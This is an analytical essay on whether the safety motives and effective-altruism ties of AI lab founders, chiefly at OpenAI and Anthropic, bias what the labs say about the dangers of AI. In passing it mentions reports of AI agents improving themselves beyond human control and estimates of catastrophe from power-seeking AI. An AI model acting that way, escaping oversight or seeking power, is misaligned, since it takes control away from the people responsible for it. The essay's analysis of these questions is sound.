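# Do the safety motives of AI lab founders shape what their companies say about the dangers of their products?

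## Which AI labs were founded by people who left other labs, and why did they leave?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Their leaders often make risk claims, which are public warnings that AI, or one of their own models, could cause serious harm. They warn that it could help with biological weapons, cause mass unemployment or even lead to human extinction. Some of these leaders profess a safety motive, meaning they say they started their companies to reduce the dangers of AI. They also have a commercial incentive, which is any gain in revenue, investment, hiring or favourable rules that a lab can expect from making or withholding a claim.

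Critics draw opposite conclusions from this mixture. Some argue that labs overstate danger because doing so benefits them, for instance by making their products look powerful. Others argue that labs play danger down because a frank account would drive away customers and limit their freedom to build. Both arguments make assumptions about the founders' motives, and the best evidence about those motives comes from OpenAI and the people who left it.

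### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed a lab with safety as "a first-class requirement" and five people to decide how to use the technology. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI's replies to it, made these messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

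Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI lab. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as saying he worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The founders also planned safeguards against themselves. In a November 2015 message that OpenAI has published, Altman promised bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

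OpenAI's founders also knew that a mission would help them hire. Brockman wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to recruit, and Musk told Altman that attracting talent was the whole point of the announcement. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman reported cheerfully that the recruits thought DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that the lab should become less open as AGI came closer.

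A safety motive and a commercial incentive appear in the same correspondence, within weeks of the launch. The fear was probably real, because Altman and Musk voiced it privately half a year before they had an organisation to promote. But even in private, Altman had a reason to express it, since Musk was a rich man who feared AI and whose support he wanted.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, then fell out with his co-founders over who would control the for-profit company they had decided they needed. He left the board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman was under oath, but he was a defendant describing events from eight or nine years earlier. Axios' *The death of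 AI idealism* (2026) points out that Musk was asking jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while overlooking his own.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and rose to vice president of research. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving with a handful of colleagues for a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online thread begun that month, lists about ten departures, which continued into February 2021. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021.

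Some of the seven had been central to the work that made OpenAI's models powerful. Amodei led the development of GPT-2, which OpenAI at first partly withheld over fears of misuse, and of its much larger successor, GPT-3. Tom Brown was first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan led the research on scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. As early as 2017, Amodei had argued in a 26-page internal essay that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. 龙 discusses the essay in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of a long article that the journalist Kevin Roose published in The Atlantic in September 2026. So the founders did not split from OpenAI's leaders over whether to build bigger models. In a talk in early 2025, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*,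 Amodei said he had thought the leadership was broadly on board with scaling.

He said they lacked seriousness about its consequences. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, heard a similar account of the split from several former employees, who said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a technology. All these accounts are recollections from people with a stake in how the story is told.

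An email from well before the split supports it. In 2017, with Musk's funding running out, Brockman and Sutskever floated what insiders called the "countries plan", under which, five people told Roose, OpenAI would auction rights to its future AGI among governments. Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that December. By one account of the email, he objected that the plan would feed an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country. Even if OpenAI's description of the plan is right, the email is good evidence about Amodei, because he wrote it three years before he had a rival company to advertise. But his objections concerned what governments might do with AGI, so the email is weak evidence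 of whether he thought OpenAI careless with its models.

A memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI is weaker evidence for the same account, because it reads as a statement of principle but would also have served as a pitch for the competitor he had in mind by then. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal describe the memo in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. Amodei contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He wrote that the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. According to 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another digest of Roose's article, the seven had already used a secret chat group to discuss which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they needed.

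The second account, which Amodei himself has come to prefer, is that he left out of distrust. "There are many valid disagreements to be had on safety," he said in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), but those alone were not sufficient reason to leave. He decided to go because he felt he was dealing with people who were dishonest about their values. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* covers an earlier interview in which he attributed the departure to the leaders' insincerity and said technical disagreement was not the reason.

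Hagey and Jin write that in 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, though he had also told those two that they could fire him. During the private trial of GPT-3, Amodei reportedly asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and later said he had found a longer one. In the negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei reportedly fought to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed the lab to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. The most likely way to carry out the clause was an acquisition, and he wanted to be sure that Microsoft could not veto one. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. Amodei reportedly added this to a record he was keeping of times he thought Altman had misled him. The dispute over the safety clause had also become a dispute about Altman's honesty, and it is hard to separate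 the two now.

Others later said similar things about Altman. In autumn 2023 Sutskever, still OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from Musk's lawsuit shows that he confirmed this under oath on 1 October 2025. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman had at times deceived her. The two accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He did not check several of her stories with the people concerned, and testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Both have since started their own AI companies.

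The third explanation is a power struggle. Hagey and Jin, relying mostly on interviews, describe years of fights over status and credit. Amodei wanted Brockman kept off the language-model project, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were to meet Barack Obama without him. In March 2020 the executives reviewed one another in writing, and the exchange between Brockman and Daniela Amodei became so bitter that Brockman offered to withdraw what he had written. This account also has one document from the time, a November 2019 email in which Altman told the board that Amodei would get "equal PR treatment" to Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed not to denigrate projects he did not believe in. When Altman came to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

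Sutskever's testimony fits this account. In his memo, Sutskever had faulted Altman for taking no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Asked whether Amodei's conditions were fair, Sutskever said his overall sense was that they were not, though he lacked precise knowledge of them. He had opposed Amodei in that dispute, still held a financial interest in OpenAI, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

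Amodei's public explanation for leaving OpenAI has become more critical over the years. In December 2020 he told colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. Anthropic's first statements, collected in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, were about research on reliable systems, although a 2021 press report in the same collection attributed the split to disagreements over direction after the Microsoft deal. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that he left to build a more trusted model. Open charges of dishonesty came later, when the two companies were fierce rivals.

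The story may have grown with the competition, but the two sides' courtesy in 2020 is poor evidence of harmony. They were then negotiating an exit that participants nicknamed "The Divorce", and 量子位 reports that one item under discussion was whether either side could speak ill of the other in public. Most plausibly, all three accounts are partly true. Amodei had objected to OpenAI's plans on moral grounds since 2017, he came to believe that Altman would not keep his word, and he wanted more power than Altman would give him. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous and its managers unreliable has a principled reason to want control of it, but the documents don't show whether Amodei wanted control for that reason or out of ambition.

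### Founders who gave other reasons

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, whose launch statement named a safe superintelligence as its only goal and only product. In a deposition, he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and that the company's purpose was "a new and different kind of research". He gave a scientific motive and did not mention safety in either answer, but this is weak evidence that safety did not motivate him, since a witness in a hostile deposition has good reason to say little.

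The founders of Mistral, the leading French lab, did not say they had left their old jobs over safety. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to start the company in Paris in 2023. They offered efficient models that anyone could download and a European alternative to the American companies. Skilled technology workers often leave large employers to compete with them, so leaving a lab is not by itself evidence of a safety motive. Showing one requires evidence such as the 2017 email.

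### Four kinds of risk claim

Anthropic has made at least four kinds of claim about risk, which differ in who can check them and when. People arguing about whether labs "hype" danger tend to treat everything a lab says as one message.

Some claims concern a particular model. In his 2025 talk Amodei said that Anthropic's latest model had not reached "ASL-3" but was getting there. ASL stands for AI safety level, a scale Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. A model at level 3 could let an unskilled person do work towards chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise need, say, a doctorate in virology. Outsiders with access to the model can test a claim about its level within weeks.

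Other claims concern future AI. In the same talk, Amodei predicted that AI systems would eventually be able to do everything people can do, in every industry, and that if society handled this badly there was "maybe not that much room for error". Tests of current models can't settle this prediction, so the evidence is the trend so far and his forecasting record.

A third kind of warning supports a policy. Amodei said it worried him that the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched the engineering of American labs, and he called limits on chip exports to China "quite essential". He argued that better methods get more out of each dollar of computing, but more computing still produces a better model, so keeping an adversary from a billion-dollar training run matters more as methods improve. A listener can judge the danger and the policy separately, and the policy may also benefit the speaker's business.

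The last kind appears in legal filings. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. Investors can sue a company that hides a material risk, so lawyers have a reason to include the warning regardless of what the founders believe.

### Sincerity, accuracy and cause

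One can ask whether Amodei believed his claim that the model was close to ASL-3, whether it was true, and whether he would have made it if he had not founded a safety-minded company or had nothing to sell. People who argue about the labs' motives often answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

Whether a claim is sincere, whether it is accurate, and whether a motive caused it are questions that call for different evidence. To judge sincerity, it helps to compare what someone says in public with what they say in private or do at some personal sacrifice. Accuracy has to be judged by testing the model, and the speaker's state of mind doesn't affect the result. A motive caused a claim if, without the motive, the speaker would have said something different or kept quiet. Nobody can rerun history, so the usual substitute is to check whether comparable people who lack the motive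 say the same thing.

Whether a claim is sincere, what motivated it and whether it is true are separate questions. A founder can sincerely believe a false forecast, and a marketing department can repeat a correct warning without caring whether it is true. Musk had a rival company and much to gain from damaging OpenAI. That is a fair explanation of why he sued, but it isn't evidence that the emails his lawsuit revealed are misleading. A motive can also lead to a claim without making it false. For example, a founder who worries about bioweapons may pay for tests that a less worried founder would have skipped, and then report the results.

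### Who starts a safety-minded lab

Safety motives and risk claims could match perfectly without the motives producing the claims. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and that also had ties to some of the company's first investors. Such people feared AI before they joined the company. This is a selection effect, in which people join a group because they already hold its views.

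An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI researchers think AI could be catastrophic, and that 16 of those 20 say so publicly wherever they work, as do eight of the other 80. If a new lab hires ten people, all from the worried 20, on average eight of them, or 80 percent, will make risk claims. A lab that hires at random from all 100 can expect 24 percent of its staff to do so. Someone comparing the two might well conclude that the first lab trains its people to warn about AI, but in this example neither employer influences what its staff say. The first lab's researchers already believed AI could be catastrophic, and that belief explains both why they joined and why they speak publicly about the risk.

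Timing helps separate selection from influence, and several founders clearly feared AI before they started their labs. A commenter in *OpenAI Email Archives* notes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and met Bostrom in 2015. Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine-learning systems cause accidents, which appeared in June 2016 while he was still at Google.

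Selection does not explain when Amodei began warning the public. According to Hagey and Jin, he argued with Brockman in a San Francisco group house in early 2016 over whether AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Brockman thought they should, while Amodei preferred to go to the government first and not broadcast the boldest expectations. Ten years later, Amodei was among the most outspoken public voices on the subject. Brockman's side may have coloured the story, but if it is roughly right, Amodei believed in the danger before Anthropic existed and began regularly warning the public only after it was founded. The models had become far more capable in the meantime, which may be the whole explanation, but he had also co-founded a company.

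To found a frontier lab, a person has to believe both that AI is dangerous and that building it, in the right hands, is a good response to that danger. Researchers who accept the first belief but reject the second stay away or leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, and two months later he was speaking to protesters outside its headquarters. The people who remain to speak for such a lab are therefore likely to be more worried than most of their profession about what AI could do, and more confident than many who share that worry that their own company can handle it.

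## How are the labs tied to effective altruism, and does the tie bias their warnings?

Many of the people who brought that pair of beliefs to Anthropic knew one another through effective altruism (EA), some since graduate school. Critics think this is reason enough to discount the company's warnings, because people already convinced that AI may end in catastrophe will see signs of it in whatever they build. The ties are easy to establish, but their effect on the company's risk claims is much less clear, and the critics disagree about it.

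### Friends, family and first investors

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. Dario Amodei, then a physics student at Princeton, discovered its blog in 2008 and gave $10,000 through GiveWell in 2009, according to 虎嗅网's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a Chinese article that is hostile to Anthropic but useful on who knew whom. Amodei (2010), in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, described on the same blog how he struggled to choose between a group that worked against tuberculosis in adults and one that vaccinated African children. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes him as judging an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's". Shultz finds such calculations alienating. They are typical of effective altruism, and in 2010 Amodei was applying them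 to disease rather than AI.

Dario Amodei and Karnofsky became friends, and around 2016 Dario and his sister Daniela shared a house with him in San Francisco. Daniela later married Karnofsky. On their 2017 wedding website, the couple wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism". Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, knew Dario when both were doctoral students. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Kaplan remembers a car journey they spent discussing how to investigate which causes do the most good.

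Karnofsky also built Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and EA itself. According to 虎嗅网, Open Philanthropy published a report on AI risk in 2015 and had Amodei as a scientific adviser. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. EA therefore had a presence at a frontier lab four years before Anthropic was founded.

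Anthropic's early funding came from the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led its first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. Moskovitz was another early investor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then EA's most famous donor, later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares; a jury has since convicted him of fraud. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally, but the causes the nonprofit supports will still get more money if Anthropic's shares rise.

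The movement also had a place in Anthropic's governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board, and its first five trustees, named in 2023, included the interim head of the American charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell. Anthropic says in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". Trustees with no shares can still have strong convictions, but the trust probably gives them little power to act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

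Staff, as well as money, have moved from funders linked to effective altruism to the labs. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives a first-hand account of one such move. He joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its spending, which an early slogan summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He left at the end of October 2025 and was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November, helping to design the character of its AI model, Claude. He writes that he speaks only for himself, though he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

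### A label the founders decline

Dario Amodei told a New York Times podcast in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on the subject, didn't identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz, who collects these remarks, doesn't believe either statement.

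He has a point about Daniela Amodei's disavowal, which is hard to reconcile with her marriage and the wedding website. Bankman-Fried's disgrace gave every technology executive a reason to avoid the label, and the Amodeis had more reason than most. But people can drop a label and keep its beliefs, or hold one of them without the rest. Dario Amodei's 2016 paper on AI accidents is better evidence of what he thinks about AI than whether he accepts the label. The disavowals suggest that Anthropic's leaders are careful about their image, but they don't show that the leaders misdescribe the danger.

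### Pledges and the share sale

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion when the company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The remaining 20 percent was worth $28 billion, or $4 billion each if they hold equal amounts. Nolan reports that the company's value has since fallen towards $1 trillion. At that valuation, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

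Anthropic's staff give too, and the company has long encouraged it. Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls a recruiter asking him in 2022 to pledge two-thirds of his equity. He wasn't sure whether the job offer depended on his answer, and said yes. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares, and has committed 5 percent of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, cites a TechCrunch estimate that values the fund at $80 billion, the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion. Almost none of this has reached a charity yet, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

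The fund's stake is designed to grow with the company. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its board may add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the board did this after the first such rise, the fund's stake would grow from 5 to 7 percent, and its value would slightly more than double. Anthropic rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Its examples of spending are donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers whom AI has harmed. The fund might never pay for warnings about AI. But anyone at Anthropic who hopes to do good with this money now has a charitable reason, as well as a selfish one, to want the company to be worth more.

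### Four ways the tie could bias a warning

A friendship or a pledge can change a risk claim only through some mechanism, and critics tend to conflate four possible ones. Anthropic may hire people who already believe AI is dangerous, colleagues may not challenge assumptions they share, the group may reward alarm, and money may go to causes that depend on that belief. Each mechanism would leave different evidence.

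If hiring explains the pattern, staff should have held their views before they joined and should keep them after they leave. Goertzel (2026), who runs an AGI project himself, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that this was true of Coxon and that he brought his ideology to the labs rather than acquiring it there. The press covered Coxon's resignation as the story of a programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works, which had reportedly taken money from two EA funds, and that in 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours, EA's careers charity, was advising talented young people to take jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic and change them from within.

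Parts of Goertzel's argument are poorly supported. He calls the scholarship figure "online gossip at this point", because the records of who received what no longer seem to be public. He also grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and that joining a lab to change it is not a stupid idea. But his main point is fair. An engineer who becomes alarmed at work after starting with no view provides some evidence about the work, and more than one who was already alarmed on arrival. Carlsmith also fits this pattern, since he had written about AI catastrophe for years before Anthropic hired him.

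Because of this selection effect, the number of worried employees is a poor guide to the danger. But holding a belief before taking the job doesn't make it more likely to be false.

People who leave a group and talk to others ought to start noticing assumptions that went unchallenged inside it. Zarkesh (2026) describes something like this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in late summer 2026. He writes that intelligent, well-intentioned people find it particularly hard to recognise biases they share, and that he did not appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

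Zarkesh revised his belief that Anthropic's competitors are too untrustworthy to lead, not his belief that AI is dangerous. Anthropic justifies working at the frontier largely by saying that worse people would otherwise be in front. In his view, this gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI's leaders and of China, because the more charitable its staff become towards rivals, the harder they find it to defend their own acceleration. If Zarkesh is right, the bias should appear mostly in what Anthropic says about other developers and in the policies that rest on those claims, such as limits on chip exports, and much less in its estimates of what AI could do. He is one former employee, and because few people leave Anthropic, those who do may be unusually critical.

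Vendrov's memories of 2022 and 2023 offer evidence on both sides. Over lunch, someone said that they were all there because of "x-risk", short for existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. A teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. After an awkward pause, the subject changed. Yet Vendrov also found the leaders very responsive to criticism. He doubted that the company's alignment research would work on more powerful models, and people were willing to argue with him, but he complained that he could not win. He wrote almost entirely from memory and warns that he gives only the gist of what people said.

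Open Philanthropy at least tried to guard against the problem. Carlsmith says his team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and show where it went wrong, even if they did not trust its staff. In 2021 his own report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised that to more than 10 percent. He probably would have started higher if he had only been repeating a shared belief. But even a 5 percent chance would justify a lot of spending, which his employer had already begun.

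The evidence that the group rewards alarm is weak. If it did, people would sound more frightened in front of colleagues than in private, and doubters would lose standing. Vendrov doesn't report that his teammate suffered for the remark at lunch. He does recall a co-founder complaining, after an evening of free sushi, that the company was not there to get rich and that he would rather serve rice and beans. That suggests people there respected earnestness, but being earnest about money is different from being alarmed about AI. Goertzel's example of Coxon is better. More than a hundred million people read Coxon's resignation post within a day, and he now hopes to work on public forecasts about AI. But it was the general public that rewarded him, and it might have done the same for someone who had never heard of EA. An anonymous survey that found lab staff much calmer than their public statements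 would be far stronger evidence than these stories.

In 2025 nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants, or 58 percent, went to "long-term and existential risk", according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Most of that was for AI safety, while global health and development received about $150 million. Jacobin argues that the grants sustain a self-selecting community of conferences, think tanks and fellowships. The people in those jobs would be poorer if the world stopped worrying about AI. But Jacobin gives no cases where a group's conclusions moved with its grants, or where a funder dropped researchers who had found the risk to be low, and a critic would need such cases to show that the money changes what these people say. The movement also still funds causes unrelated to AI risk. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving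 raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

The share sale also makes it harder to tell how money influences what safety groups say. A safety nonprofit that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff gains when donors fear AI, but it may lose out if it attacks Anthropic. The new wealth could soften criticism of the company more than it amplifies warnings about the technology.

Wang (2026) makes a broader accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in The Stanford Review, a student paper. He alleges that effective altruists used a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Most large political campaigns involve this sort of coordination. If Wang is right, the campaigners are organised, but that doesn't settle whether they are mistaken.

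The critics' strongest argument combines these mechanisms. People who feared AI founded a lab, hired others who feared it and became very rich. Many of the groups that a journalist or legislator would ask for a second opinion draw on the same donors and the same pool of recruits. When such a group agrees with Anthropic that AI is dangerous, the two judgments are not fully independent.

### Good intentions as an excuse

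Two other critics focus more on what the founders' good intentions allow them to do than on where their fears came from. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, criticizes utilitarianism, which has shaped much of EA and holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. She writes that in practice it often lets people convince themselves that self-serving acts are for the general good, especially when money is the main means of doing good. Some effective altruists have defended mansions and expensive restaurants as a way to attract rich donors.

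The same reasoning could excuse a misleading risk claim. Someone who judges statements by their results might exaggerate a danger to win a good law, or play one down to keep the most careful lab in business. Stock's argument is therefore a reason to be wary of what such a person says, but it doesn't show whether they would overstate or understate a danger. It also applies to more than those who judge statements by their results, since people of every moral outlook persuade themselves that what benefits them is right.

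Scharpf is an economist who has spent two decades building social enterprises. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), she complains that EA took its methods from development economics, and that technology companies now use it to make reckless money-making look virtuous. One of her examples is Anthropic, which warns investors of existential risks from a technology it continues to build. She argues that promising to give away billions doesn't excuse this.

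Goertzel thinks the ideology inflates the danger. But Scharpf's complaint that EA gives Anthropic moral cover matters only if the danger is real, because otherwise Anthropic would have no risk to excuse. A reader can accept her complaint and still think Anthropic's warnings are correct, or even too mild.

### Worry outside the movement

Effective altruists did not invent the fear of intelligent machines, which is much older than their movement. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention people need make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Turing and Good had no movement to please, but the age of their worry doesn't prove it is sound, because they also had no working system to study. Even 虎嗅网, which describes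 effective altruism in the language of cults, says that Karnofsky's kind of established philanthropy was at first unenthusiastic about such predictions.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, began to warn publicly that it could end in catastrophe. Neither of them works for Anthropic or became concerned about AI through EA. Their agreement supports the general claim that AI could be catastrophic. It does much less to support the belief that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, which Zarkesh gave up after he left. The affiliation is more likely to have distorted that belief, because far fewer people outside the company's circle share it.

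### The split of 2026

The safety movement and Anthropic have fallen out despite their EA ties and the large amount of charitable money on the way, so those ties do not make everyone say the same thing. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan. He said many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful AI by themselves. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and remained true to that vision.

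Adler has interests of his own, since he co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) has not broken with Anthropic so completely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he calls it a frustrating company that sometimes takes bold stands even when they hurt it, and at other times disappoints him deeply. He thinks it can be the best of the labs and still not be good enough.

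The movement's split over Anthropic shows that it does not work as the company's publicity department. The worry about shared assumptions remains, because both sides agree that AI could kill everyone and disagree about whether Anthropic makes this more likely. Their disagreement will do little to reassure someone who doubts that AI poses this danger.

Several of Anthropic's old allies, however, think it now says too little about the dangers, although the argument from affiliation implies that they should be the people most satisfied with its warnings. Scharpf says the company's prospectus has more than 90 pages of warnings about catastrophic or existential risks. Mowshowitz, who worked through the same document, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and he accuses the company of "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

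## How could a lab gain by exaggerating or understating the danger of its products?

Most people who distrust the labs' warnings suspect that companies exaggerate the danger because fear is good for business. Mowshowitz makes the less familiar complaint that Anthropic understates it. A company that sells AI could plausibly gain either way, depending on its audience and what it wants from them.

### The exaggeration argument

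According to the exaggeration argument, labs warn of more danger than the evidence supports because warnings make a product seem powerful or its maker trustworthy, and that impression brings revenue, investment or favourable rules.

Profiting from a warning doesn't show that a lab has exaggerated it. A company can profit from a true warning, as a maker of smoke alarms does when it tells people how many die in fires. To show that profit leads labs to exaggerate, a critic has to show both that they would say less about the danger if warnings weren't profitable and that they claim more danger than the evidence supports.

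Critics also disagree about how labs profit from fear of their products. Some think the fear works as advertising. Others think it attracts cautious business customers, lets labs charge more for restricted access, or helps them get the laws they want. Evidence for one of these explanations does little to support the others.

### Danger as advertising

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card" describing how it trained and tested the model and what went wrong. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likens these documents to the side effects listed in a drug commercial, except that the labs volunteer them. The article suggests that labs may do this because a frightening story is "the best advertising money can't buy". OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 is the source of one much-repeated story about the model, but it left out the prompts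 and interventions that people had supplied. The omission made the model look more independent than it was, which is some evidence of exaggeration, though it doesn't show why OpenAI left those details out.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, calls AI companies' public warnings about their own products "doom trolling". *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport is criticizing *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report about AI agents improving themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the labs believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop work and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. His New York Times article, *Dear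 A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, suggests two motives for insincere warnings. The companies may want their technology to look powerful while they prepare to sell shares, or they may want to attract engineers from a culture where such fears are widespread.

Both motives are plausible. OpenAI's founders discussed in 2015 how their mission would help them recruit, and Anthropic's report came out five months before its share sale. But Newport's dilemma leaves out the view Anthropic's founders profess, that careful people should stay ahead of careless ones. Zarkesh came to think this view mistaken, but someone can think that without believing that the people who hold it are lying. The comparison with Ford is also flawed, because a lab that stopped making its models would leave its rivals' models on the market, whereas if Ford stopped making its trucks, no new ones would catch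 fire.

A company can also make its model look powerful without frightening anyone, for example by promising new medicines, so it has less reason to exaggerate the danger. A critic could answer that buyers doubt boasts but believe an admission of danger, because it seems to go against the company's interest. That may be right, but the tactic would work less well the more people suspected it, and by 2026 the suspicion was common.

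Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a more innocent reason why the warnings can sound inflated. The big labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance, so they often warn about progress that outsiders can't yet observe. This explanation works only until a model goes on sale, because outsiders can then compare the model with what the lab said.

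### A reputation for caution

A bank or hospital that buys AI worries about leaks, errors and embarrassment, and may prefer a supplier known for being careful. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) cites business research showing that a good reputation helps companies stay competitive. It also notes that a company can use a good cause to improve its image while its practices do harm.

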